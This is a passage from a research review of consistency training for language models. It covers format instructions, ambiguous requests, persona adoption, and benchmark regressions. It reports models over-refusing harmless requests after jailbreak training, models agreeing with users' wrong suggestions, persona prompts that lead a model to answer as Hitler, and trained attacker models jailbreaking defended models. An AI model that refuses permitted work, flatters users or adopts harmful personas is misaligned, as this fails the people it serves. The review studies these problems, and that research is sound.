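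$$\mathcal L_{\text{rot}}=-\log\frac{e^{q\cdot k_{\text{same}}/\tau}}{e^{q\cdot k_{\text{same}}/\tau}+e^{q\cdot k_{\text{new}}/\tau}+\sum_{k^-}e^{q\cdot k^-/\tau}}.$$

The loss now pushes a photograph and its rotated copy apart. To lower this loss, the shared features have to retain the angle, even though the first set of vectors discards the angle. LooC raised accuracy on the first task above MoCo's original figure and recovered half of the accuracy lost on object recognition.

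Even with LooC, rotation helped on some tests and hurt on others. Accuracy on photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints rose from 29.2% with ordinary MoCo to 34.2%, but accuracy on blurred and otherwise degraded photographs fell from 48.2% to 42.7%. Colour can also matter because it helps tell species of birds and flowers apart. LooC with colour and rotation identified 44.0% of the plants and animals in a set of 1,010 species, compared with 36.2% for MoCo with colour alone. Most of that gap probably isn't due to LooC's separate vectors, because LooC led by only 41.7% to 39.5% when both methods used the same three kinds of alteration.

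These networks learned from scratch and had no instructions specifying which feature a user needed. A language model with a small adapter might lose much less. But the experiment shows that a useful test has to require the feature that the model was trained to ignore.

### Which users should get the same response

Pres and colleagues argue for optimising consistency, but they think only some prompts call for invariance to a user's background. In their view, models get much of their power from inferring things about the user and responding accordingly. For example, a user's home town should affect the answer to "When does the sun set tonight?" but not the answer to an arithmetic question.

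One proposal is to divide users into groups by stated preferences, so that responses are stable within a group but can differ between groups. Each group *g* has a set of principles $C_g$. Two users in the same group who send the same request should get responses that agree in content and satisfy $C_g$. For users in different groups, a function *d* equals 1 if the groups' principles conflict on the request and 0 otherwise. Identical responses are acceptable when *d* = 0, but when *d* = 1, each response has to satisfy its own group's principles and not the other's.

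Suppose one user asks for brief answers and another for full explanations. They should get different responses to "How do vaccines work?", so *d* = 1. For "What is the capital of Peru?", one word may suit them both, so *d* = 0. If a trainer treats the two users' vaccine prompts as variants of each other, both might get a medium-length explanation that neither wanted. Pres and colleagues call this failure collapse to an "average" policy. They apply the same scheme to tone and format when the prompt states them, and they say that preferences should come from the user rather than from guesses based on protected attributes such as race.

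The scheme makes the trainer's problem more precise but doesn't solve it, because someone still has to supply *d*. Pres and colleagues think current language models could do this. That may work for explicit preferences, but with the robot instructions, automatic filters passed many paraphrases that changed the task, which is a reason to check a sample by hand. Pres and colleagues also leave open how often consistency training makes a model too rigid for tasks that depend on context.

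### Forty-four personas

An experiment by Gautam and colleagues comes closest to testing this for roles, although they designed it to test safety. A language model given a series of innocuous facts about Hitler, such as his birthplace and diet, may start answering as Hitler. The researchers collected facts about 24 harmful personas (14 historical figures and 10 fictional villains) and 20 harmless ones, including Mozart, Marie Curie and Rosa Parks.

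They put up to 32 facts before a question. Two questions, "What is your name?" and "What are you known for?", tested whether the model adopted the persona. Two others were about power, including one about being ruler of the world. GPT-4 Turbo scored the responses to the power questions from 0 (least safe) to 100 (safest). The tested model answered each question three times, so each result for a single persona comes from six responses.

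The training data mixed 200 persona examples, all using facts about Hitler, with 200 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. For the persona examples, the clean prompt was the question without the facts. The table gives the averages with 32 facts.

| | Harmful personas: adopted, % | Harmful personas: safety score | Harmless personas: adopted, % | Harmless personas: safety score |
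|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 93 | 11 | 97 | 90 |
| BCT | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| MLPCT | 0 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| AttCT | 49 | 49 | 52 | 98 |
| ACT | 39 | 69 | 49 | 96 |

BCT worked perfectly against harmful personas on this test, including the 43 personas absent from its training data. Gautam and colleagues also call it selective, because its score for harmless personas stayed high. In a summary on the LessWrong forum, Gautam, Shah and colleagues write that only BCT preserves the model's ability to engage constructively with biographical context.

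The results don't support the claim that BCT is selective. After BCT, the model never adopted a harmless persona either. In the tests of harmful personas, the original model had a safety score of 100 and adopted no persona when it received no facts. After BCT, the model had the same results for every persona when it received 32 facts, as one would expect if it had learned to ignore them. The safety score can't rule this out, because a response about power can be safe without using the biography. BCT trained on Gandhi had the same effect as BCT trained on Hitler. Gautam and colleagues explain that the model had learned not to adopt any persona from biographical context. That seems right, but it would mean that the model did not distinguish harmful personas from harmless ones.

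The experiment doesn't settle whether the model lost anything useful. A user who pastes in facts about Mozart and then asks the model for its name may well prefer to hear that it is an AI model. On the other hand, the facts were written as questions and answers, and continuing a pattern of examples is a normal use of a language model. The experiment also doesn't show that BCT harms storytelling, since the prompts never included an explicit request to play a role.

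The training data also limit how far the result generalises. Gautam and colleagues drew their training questions from a pool of 19 that included all four test questions. If they drew evenly, about 42 of the 200 examples used a test question. The model was therefore tested on familiar questions, though mostly with new personas. BCT may have taught it fixed responses to those questions without much effect on how it answers others, such as a question about Mozart's sister when it is playing Mozart.

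MLPCT's scores are harder to explain. It scored exactly 100 on each of the 24 harmful personas and exactly 60 on each of the 20 harmless ones. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the model had lost the ability to engage with biographical context. But the questions were identical for both groups, so a model that ignored the biographical facts would respond to both in the same way, and a consistent judge would give them about the same score. To produce these results, the model would have to distinguish the harmful personas from the harmless ones and then treat every persona within a group alike.

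A difference in how the two groups were run or scored seems more likely. ACT's results also suggest this. The four harmless personas that the ACT-trained model never adopted scored only 60 to 80, while the three harmful ones it never adopted scored 98 to 100. Reading the responses should show whether the score of 60 is due to the model or the judge. Until then, that score is poor evidence that MLPCT damages harmless uses of context.

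AttCT kept a score of 98 on harmless personas but protected only partially against harmful ones. It roughly halved persona adoption in both groups, so it wasn't selective either. The gap in safety scores between the groups narrowed from 79 points to 49, although Gautam and colleagues say it widened. They also suggest that ACT suppressed personas with explicit ideological content, such as Hitler and Saddam Hussein, and left more purely biographical ones, such as Attila, but this doesn't explain why ACT completely suppressed Darwin and Pythagoras in the harmless group. With six responses per persona, some of this variation is probably chance.

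Two details of the set-up need correcting before anyone repeats the experiment. The model is Gemma 3 27B in the main text but Gemma 2 27B in the appendix, which also cites the Gemma 2 report, so Gemma 2 is probably right. The appendix also gives each persona 16 facts, which is too few to draw 32 without repeats.

A second experiment shows that BCT doesn't always make a model ignore biographies. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers, then tested it on five harmful personas. When the biographical facts came before the question, the average safety score rose from 52.6 to 62.5, mostly because the Hitler persona's score rose. When the same facts came after the question, in a block labelled as background, the average fell from 77.8 to 48.0. Ordinary instruction training also lowered the second score, to 67.8, so perhaps a third of the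 fall was unrelated to consistency training. Gautam and colleagues think the model had become more cooperative in general, including with implied requests for role-play. What a model learns to ignore evidently depends on the training examples and can't be reliably inferred from the name of the method.

### Requested formats

A format instruction is often only a few words long, but if the model misses it, a program may be unable to use the response. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury asked eight open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories. The response had to be a JSON object containing the category, a supporting quotation and three short phrases from the text. They worded the instructions in four ways, keeping every requirement. The table gives four of the models' shares of responses that contained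 valid JSON.

| % | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97.1 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 96.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6 | 31.2 | 97.9 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 96.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 38.2 | 28.9 | 88.6 | 14.1 |

Qwen and Llama usually chose the same category under every wording, with agreement often above 90%, even when they stopped returning JSON. Maiti and Chowdhury limited responses to 150 tokens, which may have cut off some that began with an explanation. Even so, a program that required JSON would have failed on about two thirds of Qwen's responses to the first paraphrase. Responses with valid JSON could still miss other requirements, and no model met all of them more than 58% of the time under any wording.

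The study gave these models no prompt-invariance training, and their failures are the kind that such training should fix, since the instructions had the same meaning. But the result depends on what the loss compares. A loss that compares only the chosen categories, as F²C's majority vote does, will penalize Qwen very little. BCT compares every token of the response, so it would also teach the format, if the response it copies is correctly formatted.

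Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, report a similar problem in five small models from 2025. They rewrote 150 requests in five ways each. When the original request asked for a bare label or a single choice, only about 22% of responses to the rewritten versions contained the correct label. Liu and Meng report that the other 78% gave none of the permitted answers and were often conversational prose. These figures do not account for responses with a permitted but wrong label, so the 78% may include some of those.

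A model that answers in prose has failed to follow instructions if the rewritten prompt still asks for only a label. If the rewrite removed that instruction, prose is a reasonable response, and training the model to give a bare label anyway would make it over-invariant.

The same problem can arise with wrapped prompts. If "Reply in JSON" is mistakenly treated as a wrapper, as the customer's correction about the receipt could be, BCT will train the model to reply in its usual prose. A trainer can exclude such pairs fairly easily, but it is harder to know whether a model that has learned to disregard remarks in front of questions will also pay less attention to format instructions there.

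### Tests that are still missing

No study appears to have tested proofreading, translation between registers, responses to dialect or obedience to format instructions before and after prompt-invariance training. The closest result is a by-product of Gautam and colleagues' work on repeated rejection. On 200 multiple-choice questions, the original model gave 26 answers that their program couldn't read as a choice. That number fell to 8 after BCT and to 3 after ordinary instruction training. BCT therefore didn't harm the model's ability to follow this very simple format. The improvement may not be due to BCT itself, though, because half of its training data consisted of ordinary instructions.

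Proofreading would be easy to test. Researchers could give the model questions with spelling mistakes, ask it either to answer them or to list the mistakes, and compare its results before and after training. If it became better at answering but worse at listing mistakes, it would have lost sensitivity to spelling. The comparison would need the same clean-prompt control as a measurement of effective rank.

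Several benchmarks, including RoleLLM, CharacterEval and PersonaGym, already measure how well a model keeps to a character. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) distinguishes qualities that a role may improve, such as expert reasoning, from requirements that should hold in any role, such as following explicit instructions and not inventing specific details. Explicitly asking Gautam and colleagues' BCT model to play Mozart in such tests would show whether it still can.

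## Requests with more than one reasonable reading

Some requests leave out something the answer depends on, often because the user hasn't noticed that there is a choice. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" Sterling Holloway voiced it in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film. They count a question as ambiguous if it has more than one correct answer, treating different phrasings of one answer as the same.

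They separate this from the ambiguity that a particular model can act on. A model with information about only the 2016 film can give just one answer, even if the question allows several. A model with information about both films can respond well with a clarifying question or with both answers. It can also use a slight hint in the wording. For example, "Who does the snake's voice in The Jungle Book?" is just as ambiguous, but the present tense hints at the newer film.

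According to *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), people working together on a task rarely asked about ambiguous wording and acted on a presumed reading, which sometimes caused confusion later. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) instead trained models to give each reading and its answer in a single response. They rewarded the models for covering every valid answer when a request was ambiguous and for avoiding spurious alternatives when it was clear.

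When a request could refer to either of two films, a model can ask which one the user means or answer for both, and either response can stay the same under every wording. A model that answers for the film the wording favors has to change its response when the wording favors the other film.

### Two wordings that lean different ways

Suppose a model names exactly one actor in each answer. When asked who "voiced" the snake, it answers for the 1967 film (reading A) with probability 0.7 and for the 2016 film (reading B) with probability 0.3. When asked who "does" the voice, it reverses these probabilities. These invented numbers illustrate how differently the losses treat the same disagreement.

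The JS divergence between the two distributions is 0.08. If training reduces it by moving both equally, both end at 0.5. BCT with the past-tense wording as the clean prompt gives the other wording the same probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, if it trains on enough sampled responses. A majority vote needs a third wording to break the tie. If the third also favours A, A becomes the label for all three, and cross-entropy keeps falling until A has a probability of 1.

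| | Probability of A ("voiced" / "does") | Entropy, nats | Chance of the film the wording favours ("voiced" / "does") | Chance that both wordings get the same film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Averaging | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Copying "voiced" | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.58 |
| Majority label | 1 / 1 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 |

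Averaging preserves the model's uncertainty but loses the lean. Copying leaves the entropy unchanged, so a check on entropy would find nothing wrong, yet users of the present-tense wording now get the film it favours only 30% of the time. The majority label removes the other reading altogether. (The majorities in Flip-Flop Consistency, the method of Hejabi and colleagues, were sometimes unreliable even on questions with one right answer.)

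The last column shows that an invariance loss of zero doesn't guarantee consistent responses. After averaging, the two wordings have identical distributions, but two users still get different films half the time. They get the same response every time only if the model always picks the same film or never picks one.

Whether losing the lean matters depends on what users mean. Suppose the wordings are equally common, and 70% of the people who use each one mean the film it favours. The original model then names the intended film 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and it would reach 70% by always following the lean. If a model ignores the wording and names film A with probability *p*, its success rates are

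$$0.7p+0.3(1-p)\quad\text{for “voiced”},\qquad 0.3p+0.7(1-p)\quad\text{for “does”},$$

which average 50% for any *p*. All three kinds of training therefore cost these users the same amount on average, and differ only in who bears it. A response that gave both answers would serve everyone, at the price of a slightly longer reply.

A trainer who mistakes a clarifying remark for a wrapper, as with the correction about the receipt, can also bring back an ambiguity the user had resolved. If the user first says "We've just watched the remake", the question about the snake has one reasonable answer, but 70% of the responses copied from the bare question would name Sterling Holloway.

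### Ambiguity in the prompts used to measure sensitivity

Ambiguity may account for much of the sensitivity that researchers want to remove. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) point out that many studies use minimal prompts that state neither the task nor the permitted labels. They compared ten such prompts with ten that gave clear instructions. For the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, clear instructions raised average accuracy from 43.6% to 57.0% and cut the standard deviation across prompts from 14.4 points to 0.6.

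The instructions didn't always help. On a news-sorting task, the base models did worse with them when Pecher and colleagues read the models' choices from token probabilities. Still, *Say It Another Way* (2025) also reports that paraphrasing changed accuracy more when the context was ambiguous than when it was clear, perhaps because models make more mistakes on ambiguous contexts anyway.

A trainer who selects the requests on which the model's answers vary most will probably collect a disproportionate number of ambiguous ones. For some of these, a clearer prompt would be a better fix than training.

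### When the model cannot match its target

OPCT, the on-policy method, minimises the reverse KL divergence from a frozen teacher. If the model can reproduce the teacher's probabilities exactly, reverse and forward KL have the same optimum, and training to that optimum preserves the 0.7 and 0.3. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that the two divergences also give nearly the same updates when the model is already close to the teacher. They differ when the model can't match the teacher everywhere, for instance because a few weights have to serve many prompts.

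In the extreme case, the model can name only one film for a given question. Forward KL is then infinite, because the teacher gives some probability to a film that the model never names. Reverse KL is finite, at −ln 0.7 = 0.36 for always naming A and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 for always naming B. Minimizing it therefore favors a model that always names A and never names B. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves the general rule for a target made of separate components. A model confined to one component incurs a penalty of minus the logarithm of that component's weight, with no further penalty for omitting the others.

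Real models are less restricted, but their entropy shows the same tendency. Zucchet and Linderman trained a small Qwen3 model to imitate larger ones. Forward KL raised its entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether the training responses came from the student or the teacher. Using the student's responses raised entropy slightly. So if OPCT does narrow a model's answers, reverse KL is a more likely cause than on-policy sampling.

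The narrowing can reinforce itself when the teacher changes too. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studied a method in which the teacher is a version of the student that has seen one of the student's correct answers. In a toy problem with two equally good groups of answers, the student collapsed to whichever group it had slightly favoured at the start. A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent this, though it preserved both groups under ordinary reinforcement learning. A common answer is more likely to become the teacher's example, which makes similar answers even more common. OPCT's teacher is frozen and sees no example answer, so it lacks this feedback loop. Swarm distillation is more exposed because its targets come from the changing model.

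Minimizing the squared distance between hidden states causes a different problem. If training moves the states for "voiced" and "does" equally towards each other, they meet halfway. Later layers aren't linear, so this midpoint may represent neither film, just as the midpoint between "tea" and "coffee" represented neither drink in Dinh and Vo's JEPA study. If the choice of film were a linear function of the state, the log-odds of 0.85 and −0.85 would average to zero, giving each film a probability of 0.5. ACT moves only one side, so with a single pair the model learns to favour the film it favours on the clean prompt. ACT would average only if one state had to match several different targets.

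A hidden-state loss could also miss damage to the model's ability to recognise ambiguity. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) traces much of the ambiguity signal in the hidden states of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to a few neurons. If those neurons contribute little to the total variance, losing the signal would barely raise ACT's loss.

### Noticing ambiguity and asking about it

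Because BCT copies the original model's responses, its effect depends on how that model already handles ambiguity. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 575 ambiguous and 425 clear questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of real search questions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, though many also called clear questions ambiguous. When asked to answer the questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so in only about 5% of their responses to ambiguous ones. Models sought clarification even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

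If such a model wrote the targets for 100 ambiguous requests, about 95 of those targets would contain no clarifying question. BCT would then teach the model to commit to an answer on the wrapped prompts too, including any where it would otherwise have asked for clarification.

The models in that study, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and newer ones can have the opposite fault. In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol asked for clarification too often and GPT-4o too rarely. A fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model was better balanced but still handled ambiguous questions less well than clear ones.

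Fine-tuning can change this behaviour quickly. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), Llama and Qwen models almost never took the right action on ambiguous turns of a conversation before supervised fine-tuning, but took it 68% and 71% of the time afterwards. On clear turns, their accuracy in choosing whether to ask fell by only one or two points. Their final answers improved much less. If a modest amount of training can teach a model when to ask, training on targets that never include a clarifying question could plausibly undo it.

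### Evidence from before and after training

The failures described here are predictions based on the training losses. No study appears to have compared how a model handles ambiguous requests before and after prompt-invariance training. Han and colleagues checked OPCT and BCT for side effects on science questions, instruction-following and mathematics, but none of these tests ambiguity.

The closest evidence concerns expressions of doubt. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a 7B reasoning model solve mathematics problems with and without the solution in its prompt. Words such as "wait" and "perhaps" appeared an average of 183 times per response without the solution and about 9 times with it. They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses, either all generated with the solution or all generated without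 it, and tested it without solutions.

| Accuracy, % | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.8 | 92.2 |
| Trained on responses written without the solution | 51.0 | 90.9 |
| Trained on responses written with the solution | 20.2 | 65.5 |

The responses written with the solution were also about six times shorter, so the lost expressions of doubt may explain only part of the fall. Even so, the set-up resembles a mistake that is easy to make with paraphrases. If the clean prompt mentions the 1967 film and the paraphrase drops the year, the target will confidently name Sterling Holloway. The model then learns to respond as though it had information missing from its prompt.

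### The case for consistency

Switching between readings also fails users, especially when the wording doesn't indicate which reading they mean. One American court case depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes, phrasing the question nine ways for each. In 2,061 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model gave each verdict at least once, so an insurer and a customer could each find a wording that supported their side. Several of the question forms used negation or asked whether the model disagreed, which makes mistakes likely, and most of the models were small or had received little training beyond pretraining. But even without the four forms that most often produced the minority verdict, the verdicts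 were unanimous for only 33% of items.

*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that users asking for business recommendations should receive the same information whatever their gender or background, even though there is often no single right answer. This seems right when the difference between prompts is irrelevant to the request. But it doesn't mean the model should settle on one reading of an ambiguous request. If people disagree about what "landscaping" means, for example, the model can tell users on both sides about the disagreement.

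A trainer can therefore keep the consistency and avoid most of the harm by choosing better targets. If the clean-prompt response asks which film the user means, BCT will teach the model to ask under the other wordings as well. The training data also need clear requests with direct answers, because consistency training alone does not penalize a model for asking "What do you mean?" every time. Pres and colleagues similarly warn about models that avoid contradicting themselves by becoming overly cautious.

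Asking clarifying questions doesn't have to take more computation, but it can make users less vigilant. In a human study in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant trained to ask useful questions got better results than the untrained version while using about half as many tokens per round. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that people who had answered clarifying questions were more satisfied but spent less time checking the response. They were also more likely to leave a mistake in place if it concerned something the model had asked about.

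### An experiment that would measure the loss

A direct test would be to word ambiguous questions in several ways and ask people what they would mean by each version. Comparing their answers with the model's interpretations would show whether its preference for one reading reflects how people use the words or is just noise. If it is noise, averaging it away does no harm.

Researchers would then train copies of one model with different invariance objectives, and a control copy on clean prompts. Before and after training, they would record how often each copy asks for clarification, covers both readings or chooses one, and compare its choices with what people meant. They would also include clear questions, to check whether any copy had started asking for clarification every time. The test should also include wrappers that make the intended reading clear, such as the remark about the remake.

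The starting model should already ask clarifying questions fairly often. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate at the 5% significance level, each version of the model would need about 900 ambiguous requests if the rate fell from 5% to 2.5%, but about 350 if it fell from 70% to 60%.

If a trained copy stops mentioning the 2016 film, it may have lost its knowledge of the film or only stopped including it in answers. Tang and colleagues' CircleClar method could distinguish these cases. It prompts a model several times to list every plausible answer, has it write a clarified question for each, and then has it answer those questions afresh. An answer counts as known if the model reliably gives it again. If a copy still passes this test for Scarlett Johansson but names only Sterling Holloway when asked the original question, it has the knowledge but no longer uses it to answer that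 question.

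## Losses on general benchmarks and in safety behaviour

Hardly anyone has tested trained models on ambiguous questions or proofreading, but many researchers rerun standard benchmarks. A regression is a drop in score, after training, on a test that the training was not meant to affect. Rerunning benchmarks makes regressions easy to find, but they are hard to interpret. A model whose mathematics score drops may be reasoning worse, refusing questions, or writing answers that the marking program can't read. The drop may also not come from the invariance objective, since almost any fine-tuning can lower some scores.

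### Harmless requests refused

Training against jailbreaks can make a model refuse harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues trained five models, each on 830 to 1,330 examples of harmful requests that the original model refused in plain form but answered when they were wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. They then measured how often attacks succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, and how many harmless requests the models answered. The harmless requests, 86 from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak, all look harmful at first sight, as a question about killing a frozen computer program might. The table gives results for three of the models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

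| % | Successful attacks, ClearHarm | Answered, XSTest | Answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 54.4 [51.5, 57.4] | 69.8 [60.5, 79.1] | 95.2 [90.5, 99.0] |
| Gemma 2 2B, ACT | 16.9 [14.7, 19.0] | 69.8 [60.5, 79.1] | 93.3 [88.6, 98.1] |
| Gemma 2 2B, BCT | 2.1 [1.2, 2.9] | 67.4 [57.0, 76.7] | 92.2 [86.3, 97.1] |
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 76.4 [73.8, 78.9] | 93.0 [87.2, 97.7] | 97.1 [93.3, 100.0] |
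| Gemma 3 27B, ACT | 56.3 [53.4, 59.3] | 94.2 [88.4, 98.8] | 100.0 [100.0, 100.0] |
| Gemma 3 27B, BCT | 11.0 [9.2, 12.9] | 93.0 [87.2, 97.7] | 89.4 [82.7, 95.2] |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 67.8 [65.0, 70.6] | 89.5 [82.6, 95.3] | 98.1 [95.2, 100.0] |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT | 52.2 [49.3, 55.2] | 81.4 [73.3, 89.5] | 95.2 [90.4, 99.0] |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 2.9 [2.0, 3.9] | 77.9 [68.6, 86.0] | 73.1 [64.4, 81.7] |

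After BCT, Gemma 2 2B answered two fewer of the 86 XSTest requests, which could easily be chance. The pattern across models is more convincing. In ten comparisons, covering five models and two sets of harmless requests, BCT lowered the share answered in nine and left it unchanged in one. If BCT had no effect, all nine changes would be falls about once in 500 tries. The true probability is somewhat higher, because the models were all tested on the same requests. ACT shows no such pattern, with five rises and three falls, but it also stopped far fewer attacks.

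Gemini 2.5 Flash deteriorated by far the most. After BCT, it refused about 27% of the WildJailbreak requests, up from 2%. The training data probably explain much of this increase. Every target response was a refusal, so a model that refused everything would fit the data well. The frozen reference doesn't prevent this, because the trainer never runs it on requests that should be answered.

Irpan and colleagues left out harmless examples to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that mixing some in would fix the problem. How they chose models also affected the result. They kept the run with the best balance of safety and helpfulness on two other test sets, and some of the BCT runs they rejected lost less helpfulness but improved safety less.

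Over-refusal doesn't seem to be unique to invariance objectives, since other kinds of safety training also caused it, often more strongly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of a preferred response, here the refusal, relative to a rejected one, here the harmful answer. After DPO, Gemini answered only 63.8% of the WildJailbreak requests. Gemma 3 27B answered 76.2% after DPO and 69.9% after fine-tuning on refusals written by an older model, compared with 89.4% after BCT.

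These tests record only whether the model refused, so a vaguer or less accurate answer counts the same as a good one. The judge was a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with the researchers on 79% of a sample they had chosen to be difficult. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant information might learn to ignore too much, and that their tests could have missed a loss of attention to detail.

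### Science, mathematics and instructions

Han and colleagues reported the largest regressions when they compared BCT with OPCT, their on-policy method. In the jailbreak experiments, they trained three models on 100 harmful requests and then ran three general benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (198 difficult science questions), MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and IFEval (541 prompts with instructions that a program can check). IFEval scores here are the percentage of prompts for which the model followed every instruction.

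| % | Original | After BCT | After OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 40.9 [34.3, 47.9] | 39.4 [32.9, 46.3] | 43.4 [36.7, 50.4] |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 89.2 [86.2, 91.6] | 87.6 [84.4, 90.2] | 88.6 [85.5, 91.1] |
| Qwen3-4B, IFEval | 84.3 [81.0, 87.1] | 45.3 [41.1, 49.5] | 68.4 [64.4, 72.2] |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 57.1 [50.1, 63.8] | 16.7 [12.1, 22.5] | 37.9 [31.4, 44.8] |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 80.8 [77.1, 84.0] | 57.4 [53.0, 61.7] | 59.2 [54.8, 63.4] |
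| Qwen3-8B, IFEval | 84.1 [80.8, 86.9] | 76.9 [73.2, 80.2] | 76.2 [72.4, 79.6] |
| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA-Diamond | 62.6 [55.7, 69.1] | 3.5 [1.7, 7.1] | 57.6 [50.6, 64.3] |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 90.6 [87.7, 92.9] | 6.8 [4.9, 9.4] | 88.4 [85.3, 90.9] |
| gpt-oss-20b, IFEval | 74.1 [70.3, 77.6] | 10.2 [7.9, 13.0] | 62.1 [57.9, 66.1] |

GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guessed every answer would score about 25%. After BCT, Qwen3-8B scored 16.7% and gpt-oss-20b 3.5%. Lost knowledge can't explain scores that low, so the models must often have given no usable answer. This fits Han and colleagues' report that BCT made gpt-oss-20b refuse far more often.

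To test defences against jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained a separate attacking model against each defended model and tried it on 83 new harmful requests. The attackers succeeded on 94% of the requests against the original gpt-oss-20b and on none after either BCT or OPCT. The BCT version's result means little, because that version also couldn't do arithmetic for honest users.

On the two Qwen models, the attacker succeeded on 95% and 100% of requests before training. BCT reduced this to 16.9% and 12.0%, and OPCT to 0% and 1.2%. (These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its main text gives 12% and 4% for BCT, and its introduction has the attacker breaking 87% of requests against BCT, which looks like a defence rate written down as an attack rate.)

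With OPCT, Qwen3-8B lost about 22 points on MATH-500, nearly as much as with BCT, and 19 on GPQA. All three models got worse at following instructions, by 8 to 16 points. The paper's title includes the phrase "minimal capability degradation", which is hard to reconcile with the jailbreak results.

#### Why on-policy training might lose less

Han and colleagues attribute BCT's losses to supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of responses, which they think makes a model memorise the surface of the training data. BCT also had only one response per request and went through the data five to nine times, and its cross-entropy loss keeps falling until the model reproduces that exact text. OPCT's training signal instead averages out to zero once the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

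However, the jailbreak runs also differed in how hard they trained. BCT used a learning rate (which sets the size of each update) ten times higher than OPCT's. For gpt-oss-20b it also made more updates, about 113 against 16, if both methods used all 100 requests. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a crude measure of how far training could move the weights:

| | BCT's total relative to OPCT's | OPCT's lead, GPQA | OPCT's lead, MATH-500 | OPCT's lead, IFEval |
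|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | about 72 times | 54.1 | 81.6 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | about 5 times | 21.2 | 1.8 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | about 1.4 times | 4.0 | 1.0 | 23.1 |

The very large gap between OPCT and BCT on gpt-oss-20b is weak evidence about on-policy training, because BCT could have moved the weights much further. Qwen3-4B is the fairest comparison, and there OPCT kept a clear advantage in following instructions but almost none in science or mathematics.

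The sycophancy runs are better evidence for OPCT. The training data were 14,222 pairs of multiple-choice questions, with a user's wrong suggestion in one version of each question and not in the other. The BCT version of gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 points across the three benchmarks, while the OPCT version stayed within about 7 points of the original. The 28-point fall on MATH-500 in the paper's abstract is probably from this BCT model, since it matches none of the jailbreak results. In these runs, OPCT's training total was about twice BCT's, so harder training can't explain why BCT lost more.

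OPCT also did better than BCT at the task itself. Averaged over three models, the share of answers that followed the user's wrong suggestion fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with BCT and to 8.1% with OPCT.

Faulty training targets may account for some of BCT's loss on gpt-oss-20b. In an earlier version of the sycophancy data, some of the model's responses hit the length limit, and the software recorded the unfinished reasoning as the final answer. Training on these responses taught the model to skip its reasoning, and it collapsed. Han and colleagues removed the faulty examples, which left 12,266 pairs. Anyone training a model on its own responses evidently has to check their format as well as their content.

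None of the three benchmarks covers programming, long documents or the quality of conversation, as Han and colleagues acknowledge.

### Knowledge tests and the effect of fine-tuning itself

Losses on the multiple-choice test MMLU are usually much smaller. Irpan and colleagues' four Gemma models scored 0.1 to 1.8 points higher after sycophancy training with BCT, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.2 points lower. ACT raised three of the five models' scores but lowered Gemma 2 2B's from 61.0% to 58.6% and Gemini's from 90.3% to 87.8%, and in both cases the confidence intervals don't overlap. Irpan and colleagues write that ACT tended to have smaller side effects on MMLU, but three of the five models scored lower after ACT than after BCT.

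The source of the target responses mattered much more than the choice between BCT and ACT. Gemini's MMLU score fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when Irpan and colleagues trained it on responses written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model.

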